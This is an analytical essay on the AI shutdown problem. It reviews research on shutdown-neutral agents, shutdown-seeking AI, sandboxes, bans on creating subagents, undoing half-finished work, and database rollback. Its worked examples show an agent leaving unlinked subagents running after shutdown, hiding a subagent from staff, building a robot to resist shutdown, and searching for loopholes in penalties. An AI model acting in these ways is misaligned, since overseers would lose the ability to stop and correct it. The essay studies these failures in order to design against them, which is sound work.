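An agent that maximises its average score writes the script, but a neutral agent compares 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, and just does the work. Thornley concludes that a neutral agent never resists shutdown if resisting uses up anything it could have spent on its goal, and he thinks resisting almost always does.

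Sometimes neither action is better for every stopping time, so Thornley derives a stronger rule. The agent adds up its results across the stopping times, using weights that its own actions cannot change. Such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die, and who would therefore still save money for next year but would not pay for a bodyguard.

### What training has achieved

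Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. Each agent faces the same situation many times in a row, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats an episode length it has already chosen. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time.

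Cullen and colleagues used the same method on neural networks that had to handle unfamiliar grids, and on four fairly small language models. They score neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths. They score usefulness as the share of the best possible result that the agent achieves for the length it chose.

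| | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agents (two training methods) | 0 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.67 and 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Four language models | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.88 | at least 0.999 | 0.990 to 0.998 |

An agent that chose one of the two lengths about 70% of the time would get a neutrality score of 0.88, and one that did so about 83% of the time would get 0.65.

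On questions like the one about the legal case, the new training lowered the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Where there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. These figures are revised. In an update dated 7 October 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains that some earlier results for language models were partly due to the order of the options, so the researchers repeated the experiments with bigger models and shuffled options. The training clearly pushes the models in the intended direction, but a fall of 5 to 20 points is far from producing an agent that never gives anything up to influence shutdown.

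Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usefulness score does not reflect a loss in performance. In his example, an agent's life lasts two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time but still gets full marks, because the score compares its result with the best possible for the length it chose. Adding coins that only a longer life can reach can make this loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins would better match the everyday meaning of "useful". But an agent that maximised this average would prefer longer lives, which they are trying to prevent.

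The grid agents could only move around, and the language models answered multiple-choice questions. None of them could start another agent, so we have only the theory to predict what a neutral agent would do with subagents.

### Three plans that end at step five

Suppose the retailer's database agent is neutral and will receive its shutdown signal at step 5 whatever it does. It copies 100 records per step. It can spend a step starting a subagent that works at the same speed and would finish at step 20. Linking the subagent to the parent's stop signal takes one more step.

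| Plan | Records copied by parent | Copied by subagent up to step 5 | Copied by subagent after step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Start a linked subagent | 300 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| Start an unlinked subagent | 400 | 400 | 1,500 | 2,300 |

The parent runs for five steps in all three plans, so POST allows it to prefer any of them. If its goal is to have as many records copied as possible, it starts the unlinked subagent and then stops on time. It makes the same choice if it doesn't know when the signal will come. The unlinked subagent does at least as well as the linked one for every stopping time up to step 20, and usually better, so Neutrality itself requires the agent to choose it.

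Thornley's numerical examples count only what an agent achieves before it stops. Counted that way, the unlinked plan is worth 800 and the linked one 600, so the agent still skips the link. If linking took no time, both would be worth 800 and the agent would choose between them at random. The 2015 agent treated its construction machinery the same way.

Designers could instead measure an agent's life until its last subagent stops. The agent would then have no reason to give up anything to keep a subagent running, but it would also have no reason to give up anything for a link that only made that last stop come earlier. The designers would also need the general definition of a subagent that Armstrong doubted anyone could provide.

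### Thornley's replies

Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. When a commenter raised the problem on a forum post about the training results, Thornley gave three reasons to worry less about it.

An agent can easily copy itself by duplicating a long list of numbers, and an exact copy will be as neutral about shutdown as the original. This limits how troublesome an orphaned agent can be, because an engineer who finds the copy and sends it a shutdown signal should meet no resistance. But the copy is neutral only about its own signal, so it can keep working if nobody sends it one. The unlinked subagent in the table could be a perfect copy of its parent and still work until step 20. A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, as Hudson's test with the monitor showed, so a parent could give an exact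 copy instructions that make it behave quite differently.

Thornley also argues that altered copies are hard to make. To produce a capable agent that is not neutral, the parent would probably have to set up a training process. It would then face its own alignment problem, because the new agent might not do what the parent wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. This is a good argument about large training projects, but the parent may not need one. It could start a different model that nobody trained to be neutral, or schedule an ordinary program, which has no preferences. Small changes may also take little training. Cullen and colleagues made their language models much more neutral with one pass through 2,048 practice questions, and a similar amount of training might undo the effect.

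Finally, Thornley says that a neutral agent won't accept a loss to delay its own shutdown, so it won't accept one to create subagents in secret, and people will probably notice them. This argument works if secrecy only helps by keeping the parent running longer. But secrecy can also protect the subagent. Suppose the retailer's staff will stop the subagent at step 6 if they notice it, and hiding it takes the parent one extra step. If the parent doesn't hide it, the parent copies 400 records and the subagent copies 500, for a total of 900. If the parent hides it, they copy 300 and 1,800, for a total of 2,100. The parent stops at step 5 in both cases, so a neutral agent that counts the later work will hide the subagent.

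### A robot that resists on the agent's behalf

In one of Thornley's own cases, a neutral agent builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent has earned 2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, it will run until step 4 and earn nothing more. If the toss goes well, it could earn another 3, but there is an 80% chance that somebody will shut it down first, at step 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the toss goes well, which cuts the chance of shutdown to 20%.

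| | Average earnings if the agent stops at step 3 | Average earnings if it stops at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 |
| Robot | 2 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9 = 3.33 |

The robot makes no difference if the agent stops at step 3. It raises the average for step 4, because the toss went well in a larger share of the runs that last that long. The agent therefore builds the robot. The 2015 agent had the same motive to build an arm that pressed its button after a bad toss.

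Thornley answers that building the robot takes resources. If this lowered each average by 1, they would fall to 1 and 2.33. Under his stronger rule, with equal weights, the total would be 3.33, compared with 4.5 without the robot, so the agent would not build it. He also expects a neutral agent to use whichever available method takes the fewest resources, which is likely to be one that people can see. But with these numbers the robot is worth building if it lowers each average by less than about 0.42, and a language-model agent can start a subagent and give it a conditional instruction with a single command.

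Thornley argues more broadly that people can correct mistakes like this, because a neutral agent lets them stop it and retrain it to value lives of the same length differently. If it steals for its user, for example, they can train it to put a lower value on lives that include stealing. The same approach should work for orphaned agents. If retraining took 2,000 points off any life that left a subagent running, the unlinked plan would be worth 300 and the linked one 600, so the agent would link its subagent. This seems to be the most promising way to extend his proposal, since POST places almost no restrictions on preferences between lives of the same length. But retraining changes only the parent, and anything it started earlier keeps running until somebody finds it.

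### An AI that wants to stop

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Martin and colleagues described a similar agent in 2016. It receives negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero, so it shuts down as soon as it can. This makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

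To get work out of such an AI, Goldstein and Robinson would put obstacles between it and its shutdown. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and people could offer to open the safe once the AI had done enough work. They claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to train for. Designers could reward the AI whenever it presses a shutdown button.
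- The AI has less reason to go to extremes. A system that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep checking and making more. A system that has shut down cannot do anything further.
- The goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, and its designers find out that it had a dangerous ability.

An AI that wants to be shut down might misbehave so that people will turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can do almost nothing, so that cooperating would get it shut down sooner.

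In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that people promise to shut down once it has produced enough paperclips. It might build subagents to speed up the work, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI, like human designers, would worry that a subagent might learn the wrong goal. It would therefore want a safe design, and a shutdown goal is a safe design that suits any task. This gives the AI a reason to avoid subagents that would delay its own shutdown, but no reason to care what subagents do after it shuts down. A subagent that makes paperclips forever would still reach the quota, and the AI would already be shut down when production went far past it.

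### Helpers that make sure

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026), Conitzer raises a more serious version of the problem. Before shutting itself down, the AI might release several other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown succeeded. If its goal were permanent shutdown, it could have them guard against anyone switching it back on. This weakens the second claimed benefit, because although the AI can't take further precautions after it has stopped, helpers it built earlier can.

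Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that fears it will get only one chance to shut down, and so tries to disempower people first. They think trying to shut down immediately would be more reliable, because people might block the AI if they saw it preparing. They add that people might instead let it shut down at once. The second point weakens the first, because if people shut the AI down whenever they catch it building helpers, it gets what it wants even when it fails.

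As a remedy, Conitzer proposes giving the AI the goal of shutting down quickly and gracefully, without much effect on the world. He would also place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. An AI with any worrying ability could escape the inner one and would then immediately find a simple shutdown button. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. Designers could also set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, so an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could shut down much faster that way than by building helpers there.

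He suggests that research on minimising side effects could help ensure that the AI does nothing except press the button. But Armstrong showed that an agent can evade some of the leading impact penalties by building a subagent, which this part of the design needs to prevent.

Conitzer also gives an informal proof that the approach works under strong assumptions. An AI must be able to open the inner sandbox with weaker abilities than it would need to do anything dangerous, including creating more AI systems in the world. Developers must test an AI with those weaker abilities before they build anything stronger. That AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. The condition about creating other systems is awkward for agents like the retailer's, which start subagents as a normal part of their work. If starting a subagent opened the inner sandbox,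 the agent would shut down on its first job. If it did not, the designers would need a way to tell harmless subagents from dangerous ones.

An agent that wants other systems to stop could also cause problems. Conitzer notes that, under some theories of rational choice, the AI might stay active a little longer to help similar AIs shut down, because this would be evidence that they would do the same for it. He suggests making the goal to shut down "without outside help from other AIs", which might also remove some of the motive for building helpers. Goldstein and Robinson mention a more extreme possibility, in which an AI regards all its copies as parts of itself and tries to destroy the world to eliminate them all.

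### A narrower shutdown problem

Both proposals set out to make an agent accept its own shutdown. Thorstad's paper, from June 2026, defines the shutdown problem in a way that makes this limit explicit. Soares and colleagues had wanted a corrigible system to preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. Thorstad puts that requirement outside the scope of his paper, along with honesty towards programmers and the repair of broken safety measures. His version asks for agents that do three things:

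1. Shut down in certain circumstances when asked to.
2. Do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances.
3. Otherwise pursue their goals competently.

He starts from a similar definition by Thornley, but limits the problem to particular circumstances, replaces the button with any kind of request, and drops the requirement that agents avoid causing a request, since it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to do great harm. He then focuses on cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

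This definition does not cover the agents that an agent creates. The retailer's database agent shut down when asked and did nothing to prevent the request, so it meets the first two conditions even though three subagents were still editing customer records. In a worse case, starting subagents might lead to a catastrophe, and the definition would still require only that the agent itself shut down. A designer could apply the three conditions separately to each subagent, but somebody would have to know that each one existed and ask it to stop.

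The narrower definition suits Thorstad's purpose. Some people dismiss the danger from AI by saying we could always switch off a system that misbehaves, and others reply that the system would resist. Thorstad argues that the evidence and theorems behind this reply need much stronger assumptions than its supporters have defended. Even if he is right about resistance, switching a system off may not end the harm if agents it created are still running.

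## Is it enough to forbid a one-task system to create other agents?

Most of the designs so far let an agent create other agents and then try to ensure that those agents stop. A simpler rule would forbid an agent to create any. The retailer's database agent would have to copy the records, rewrite the website and check the result by itself, and pressing stop would leave no orphaned agents. The rule looks most plausible for a system with a bounded task, which runs only briefly and has no later work to pass on.

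### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, thinks a system limited to such tasks is probably much easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the limited kind as an AI that carries out people's orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. It does not need to be as powerful as possible, and it can ask its users questions before and during the job. Users have to explain only the job, which should be simpler than explaining everything they value.

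Yudkowsky later listed principles for building such a system in a hurry in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, part of a work of fiction. The system never tries to list every member of a category, only ten. It stops looking for a plan when it finds an adequate one or after five minutes. If the job has stages, a separate copy handles each stage and looks no further ahead than the end of that stage. One copy would move the retailer's records and exit, and an engineer would then start another to rewrite the website. Neither would have a reason to prepare anything for later.

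A ban on creating agents suits a one-task system. If the system creates no other agents, recursive corrigibility requires nothing beyond ordinary corrigibility. Any subagent breaks the rule, so nobody has to work out whether a particular one is safe, which Nayebi proved no program can always do. Soares and colleagues say that corrigibility problems emerge only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider options such as building agents without shutdown buttons. A modest system with one short job may never consider such options.

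When Yudkowsky invited readers of a forum to write their own lists, one commenter told the system to avoid outsourcing work to other agents and added "Definitely no children!!!" The commenter expected that a system following the commenter's whole list would probably do nothing directly useful at first. Yudkowsky's own list has no such ban, but it includes a requirement that the system build an off-switch into every machine and plan it makes, so that an enchanted broom with an off-switch cannot enchant other brooms that lack one.

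### The boulder

A ban on creating other agents needs a definition of what counts as one. Armstrong ran into this problem when he looked for a way to penalise his grid robot, A, for the power of its subagent, SA. To measure that power, the designers have to ask what would happen if SA turned towards the red button. But *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that SA could be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder that A sets rolling. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south. A's subagent cannot go south either, because A has programmed it not to. Armstrong sees no clear difference between a path fixed by momentum and one fixed by a program.

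A ban on creating things that make choices would permit the boulder, although it does the subagent's work. A ban on creating anything that keeps acting would cover the boulder and a great deal else. Here are both versions applied to the database job:

| What the agent sets up | Ban on starting anything that runs a language model | Ban on starting anything that keeps acting |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent that corrects mismatched rows | Forbidden | Forbidden |
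| A script that corrects the same rows by fixed rules | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The nightly copying job | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A website that reads from the new database | Allowed | Forbidden |

The narrow version of the ban allows a script that could damage the same rows. The wide version forbids the migration, because the retailer wants a website that keeps reading from the new database.

Designers could avoid defining an agent by listing what the system may do and forbidding everything else. Yudkowsky's list recommends this approach for every boundary the system draws, and it seems the best answer to the boulder. It works well when the permitted actions are few and specific. Permission to "write to the database" is too broad, because most databases can store small programs that run whenever a row changes, and the system could leave one behind without touching the scheduler or starting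 a subagent.

### Searching for a way round

Even if the designers had a good definition and turned it into a penalty, an agent might search for gaps in it. Soares and colleagues expected this of a similar penalty, on building unstoppable agents, and rejected it for that reason. In their main example, an agent gains when its programmers hold a false belief. Penalising deception does not remove that gain, so the agent looks for ways to produce that belief without triggering the penalty. They object to building a machine that looks for ways to harm its designers, even if its search is likely to fail. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

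A strict ban can strengthen the motive for this search. In the example above, unstoppable machinery was worth 100, stoppable machinery 99 and building nothing 40. Hudson's rule forbids only the unstoppable kind, so an agent that found a gap in it would gain 1. If the rule forbade both kinds, the agent would be left with 40 and could gain up to 60 by finding a gap.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates how such gaps appear with a story in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. Once they have penalised forcing any drug on people, it plans to build an external system to administer the drugs. They extend the penalty to machines, so it decides to pay humans to do it, and after that it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. Each new plan is the closest one to the old plan that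 the rules still permit. A ban on creating agents would be another such rule, and the database agent could comply with it by persuading the newsletter firm's staff to do part of the work.

The problem arises when the system is searching for means to an end, the possible actions are too varied for anyone to list, and the designers have no exact definition of what they want. A designer can safely forbid a noughts-and-crosses program to play in the centre, because the board has only eight other squares and anyone can check them all.

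There is some recent evidence that trained models search for loopholes. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions with rules and rewards. Researchers based 32 of them on real regulations, such as an American rule on share trading, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Language models trained on these simulations rediscovered about 61% of the strategies that the amendments had blocked, without direct instructions to exploit loopholes. None of the rules described was a ban on creating agents, but the experiment shows that training for a high score can be enough to make models look for loopholes.

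Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts the argument. He thinks a system that maximises some goal, minus a penalty for bad ways of reaching it, "looks totally doomed", but he expects sensible developers to build something else. On this view, the argument counts against maximisers, and a ban might work for a system that isn't one. Yudkowsky suspects that Christiano's preferred systems, which choose actions that people would approve of, would also turn out to maximise something once fully specified. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI shown enough examples of such patches might be able to infer the ones nobody wrote down. The post leaves open whether this can be done without the AI learning to manipulate people instead.

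A system that stops at an adequate result has much less to gain from evading a ban on creating other agents. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* calls this mild optimisation and describes a weakness in it. Such a system has no reason to avoid building a subagent that tries much harder, since the subagent's result will also be adequate. The ban would rule out that subagent, so the ban and mild optimisation could support each other.

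### What the ban costs

Coding agents already divide large jobs among many subagents, and a ban would make each of them work alone. Some would lose little, since Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never delegated in the SWE Atlas tests. The loss is greater when a job is too long for one agent's context window, because a ban that covers successors leaves the agent no way to continue. Physical work is harder still, because an agent that may not build machines cannot do what the agent on the 2015 building site did.

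People could divide the work themselves and start each agent by hand, as with Yudkowsky's separate copies. Christiano argues that involving people in every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical. The human work can also multiply, because a person deciding what the system should do next may need advice from other AI systems, which people must also direct. He would have the system predict what its user would say and ask her only occasionally. He expects the resulting mistakes to be ordinary errors, since even a rough model of a user predicts that she would not give an order that leads to her death. Yudkowsky replies that the whole safety problem would already be solved if every fatal outcome really were just a prediction error, and he doesn't think Christiano has shown that this is the case.

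Designers also cannot easily remove the ability that the ban covers. Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains that a general system does not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody could weaken one and leave the other alone. Similarly, a model that can write software to move a database can write software that starts an agent.

### A task whose effect has to last

The hardest case is a task whose purpose is to change the world permanently. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an action that settles whether humanity survives advanced AI or greatly improves the odds. One example is using a limited system to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Arbital treats the choice of act as the central question for limited AI. Designers need a pivotal act that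 a system could perform without also being able to do much more dangerous things.

A rule against lasting effects would forbid any such act. A wiki article also called *Pivotal act* gives an example from a published discussion between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, which is to build self-replicating machines and "use them (only) to melt all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Melting the chips is the intended effect, and "only" excludes anything else the machines might do. But factories could replace the chips within a few years. To preserve the effect, either the machines would have to keep running permanently as an orphaned process, or people would have to use the delay to arrange something better.

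Arbital's *Low impact* considers several ways to separate a task's intended effects from its residual ones, using the example of an AI asked to paint every car pink. If the designers penalise all effects, the AI has a reason to hide the new colour from the owners. Likewise, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. If the designers exempt everything that follows from completing the task, the AI may use pink paint made of tiny machines that go on copying themselves. They could exempt only the good consequences, but the AI would then need to know what people value, which a general limit on impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

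Yudkowsky's list suggests another test, which is to allow the effects that almost any ordinary way of doing the task would have. Suppose that in 99 of 100 ordinary ways to paint a car pink, people notice the colour, and in the other the paint copies itself. People noticing then counts as part of the task, unlike the copying, which is a residual effect. For the retailer, almost every way of moving the records leaves them on the new server, but few leave three subagents running.

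The test requires counting methods, and nobody has a rigorous way to do that. It can also set too low a standard. For example, a system told to shut down a nuclear power plant should release less radiation than is typical. The test seems to help least with the pivotal act, because nobody has an ordinary method for melting every GPU on Earth. If every workable method used self-replicating machines, those machines would count as part of the task.

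Arbital's fallback is to name the permitted effects in advance and have the system minimise the rest, or to have it report its largest expected effects to the operators for approval. This seems workable for a database, where an engineer could approve a list of ten effects, but approving a plan to change the whole world is much harder. According to Arbital, Armstrong made most of the early formal suggestions, and critics mostly rejected them.

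Some critics reject the whole idea of a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for using safe AI to shut down every other AI project is flawed, and that holding such a plan harms the institutions that hold it. Its sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, still calls for humanity to change course sharply, but not through a single act by a single agent. Spreading the change over many institutions would also ease the problem of what an AI leaves behind, since people would maintain the lasting effect and no system would have to leave machinery running. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* mentions another reply, that developers might get the technology for a pivotal act without building a full superintelligence. A weaker system would presumably be better at staying within a ban, if it could do the job at all.

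### Does one gap undo the limits?

Yudkowsky expects a task-limited system to be "insanely difficult" to build, compared with "impossibly difficult" for an AI that acts on its own judgement. He lists many principles to make up for the weakness of each, so that if one fails, several others should independently block the same disaster. He also mentions an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to supply the principles its designers forgot, but he would not try to build it in a hurry. The limited system therefore has no way to repair a gap that every principle leaves open.

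If a ban on creating agents fails, the new agent is not bound by the ban unless its creator passed it on. Suppose the ban fails in one job out of a thousand. A system used for one job and then discarded has a 0.1% risk, but a company that runs a thousand such jobs has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and the resulting agent may create more. Building the ban into a sealed environment is much better than putting it in the agent's goal, because a second agent inside that environment meets the same restriction.

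One forum commenter sees no barrier to achieving the properties on Yudkowsky's list through ordinary engineering, and cites KataGo, a powerful Go program that people can simply switch off. But KataGo's possible moves are fixed in advance, so it meets few of the conditions under which gaps appear.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that imperfect corrigibility can improve over time. Most agents prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so a mistake in one agent's preferences will persist in the next or get worse. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it has learned them only approximately, so it need not pass on its own errors. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a design that starts close enough to full corrigibility tends to move towards it.

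Another commenter compares the basin to a space probe that people can reprogram by radio. An awkward update makes the next one harder to send, and an update that doesn't work at all makes the probe ignore every later signal. The comparison supports Christiano for small errors and Yudkowsky for any error that cuts off correction. Creating unstoppable subagents cuts off correction, at least for the work they do.

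Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), objects to the image of a basin, which he says is an abstract way of describing how engineers test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it has a motive to interfere with this work. If Christiano is right, a ban on creating agents could do harm by stopping a nearly corrigible agent from building a better one. But if engineers make the improvements, as Gillen's account implies, they can keep the ban and build the better agent themselves.

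## Should a stopped system freeze, finish or undo its work?

Even a system that never creates another agent can leave a job half done when somebody stops it. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes a shutdown from an abort using the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink and begins by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. Pressing a working shutdown button makes the AI suspend itself to disk and do nothing more, but the machines it has already made may carry on. An AI with an abort button has built the machines so that all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves on an abort instruction, with very little further action by the AI.

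Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if people can readily switch it to having very low net impact on the world. The work already done and the abort must together change little, so the AI has to plan the abort before it builds anything. Suppose it has made a million machines that double in number every hour, and somebody improvises a clean-up that destroys 99.9% of them. Ten hours later, the remaining 1,000 will have grown back to more than a million. If the AI had built a self-destruct mechanism into the first machine, every copy would have one too.

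Elsewhere he uses the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which self-copying brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Switching off the apprentice would not stop the brooms. In Goethe's version, the apprentice splits the broom with an axe and both halves go back to fetching water, so his attempt to stop it makes the flood worse.

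Nobody wants the nanomachines once the job is cancelled, so destroying them is a good way to end it. It is less obvious how an abort should end work that people partly want.

### A half-built building

Soares and colleagues end their 2015 paper by asking what a stopped system should do about unfinished work. An agent that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. An agent that has started constructing a building could freeze, finish some or all of the work, or undo it.

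An agent that freezes gives up control of any heavy machinery it is operating as soon as the stop signal arrives, which could endanger anyone nearby. A crane with a beam in the air has to lower it before it can safely stop. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. In Krakovna's example, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Following the road would be a better default there, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

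A crane that lowers its beam before stopping is finishing a small piece of work. Letting an agent finish larger pieces delays the stop, and people usually press stop because they suspect something is wrong with the work itself. A subagent that is replacing correct customer records with wrong ones does more damage if it completes its batch. An agent whose goal is to complete the building could also define a piece too broadly. Designers can limit this by setting the maximum size of a piece in advance, such as one crane lift or one batch of 500 rows.

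Undoing the work would mean dismantling everything the agent has started to build. Soares and colleagues note that parts of the agent would then have to stay active for hours or days. People may have pressed the shutdown button because they no longer trusted the agent, yet it would be in charge of the dismantling. Soares and colleagues also warn that if a shutdown rule requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials, the agent might satisfy the wording in a way nobody intended, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. For example, an agent told to leave no hazardous waste on the site could dump the waste in a river.

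### Putting the vase back

An order to undo everything must also specify which state to restore. The obvious choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, which some impact penalties use as their inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world to show how this baseline can fail. A vase is travelling along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that saves it is penalized for the difference on every later turn. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

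An episode lasts 20 turns. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each turn with a difference. If it takes the vase off on turn 2 and leaves it there, it loses 18 points and keeps 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks on turn 5, it loses 3 points and keeps 47.

Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They trained agents with various penalties and scored them from 0, for offsetting, to 1, for saving the vase and leaving it alone. Agents with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty led to offsetting, and two scored 0. Some versions that penalized only irreversible changes avoided the problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so there was no penalty to offset. Every version with the stepwise baseline also did well, because that baseline penalizes each change once, on the turn when the agent earns the reward for it.

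An agent ordered to restore the world as if it had never acted has the same target, but the target comes from an order instead of a penalty. If the retailer's database agent had corrected 40 misspelt addresses before the engineer pressed stop, a complete undo would put the misspellings back.

### Stopping must leave people no worse off

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the point of view of the people affected. Their definition of shutdown instructability has three conditions:

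- The agent is obedient. If the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents certainly stop.
- The human is vigilant. She asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off with the system stopped, and the agent does nothing that would prevent this.
- The agent is cautious. If it stops, the human's expected utility is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

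The third condition, caution, closes a loophole in the other two. An agent could always obey and never mislead anybody, yet set things up so that stopping it would be a disaster. Suppose it runs a power network badly, at a loss of 10 to its owner, but switching it off would cause a blackout and a loss of 50. A vigilant owner leaves it running and loses 10. If the agent has to be cautious, stopping it is worth at least 0 to her, so she stops it.

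The proof works the same way. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. Otherwise, the agent may continue, but continuing is then at least as good as stopping. The human's expected result is therefore at least as good as if the agent had stopped, and caution ensures that the expected result of stopping is at least zero.

Whether the cautious choice is to freeze, finish or undo depends on the situation. A crane that drops its beam when it loses power fails the test, but one that lowers the beam first may pass. The test also affects how an agent should work before anyone presses stop. The database agent left a nightly job that overwrites the new database and a code change that makes the website depend on that database. If the agent had cancelled the job before opening the code change, the engineer could have stopped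 it between those two steps without putting customer data at risk.

The condition concerns an average, though. If nine stops in ten are worth 10 each and the tenth is worth −80, the average is 9 − 8 = 1, and the agent counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects how much people dislike such risks. Designers also can't check the condition without knowing what people value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if they had an accurate utility function, they could build an agent to maximise it, and that a corrigible system was supposed to remain safe when its utility function was wrong. As a partial substitute, they suggest penalties such as attainable utility preservation, which favour small or reversible effects without requiring knowledge of people's values. That seems reasonable for the agent's own actions, but a penalty that an agent can evade by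 building a subagent is a weak guarantee that the subagent's work is reversible.

### Rollback and sagas

Database engineers dealt with half-finished work long before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all, and whose effects survive later failures. If a subagent is correcting 500 rows in one transaction and stops after 200, the database restores those 200 rows to their old values, which engineers call a rollback. The subagent can freeze at any point because the database does the undoing.

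This protection is a problem for long jobs, because a long transaction holds on to database resources and delays short ones (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987, *Sagas*). If the whole migration were a single transaction, customers might have to wait hours to change their addresses. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga, so that other work can take place between the steps. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

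Compensating actions bring about an acceptable state, which may differ from the original one. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car. It can compensate by cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The traveller again has no trip, but the airline may keep a fee, and somebody else may have missed the last room while the agent held it.

A saga is close to what Yudkowsky asked for, because the engineer writes the cancelling action together with the booking action, before either runs. The main difference is that something must keep running to carry out the compensating actions, though it need not be the stopped agent.

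### Undo for AI agents

Agents complicate this pattern because they choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write the whole sequence in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a planning system for groups of agents that records each step's inputs, outputs and context. The system can use these records to reverse a step even when the agent that took it is no longer available, which is what an engineer needs after a shutdown. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, in which a separate Undo Agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them when a severity measure worsens.

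Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, which the model can get wrong. Their software records every tool call in a log. It looks up the matching reverse action, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight", in information from the tool's makers or the developer, and asks a language model only if it finds none. When a step fails beyond repair, the software works backwards through the log, running the reverse actions. On complex problems in two sets of tests, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by language models, in both time and the amount of text processed.

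This design makes the risky assumption that if the software cannot find a reverse action, the original action had no effect. The retailer's email to the newsletter firm has no reverse action, so an undo could skip it and report success. Perera and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one that may need more work.

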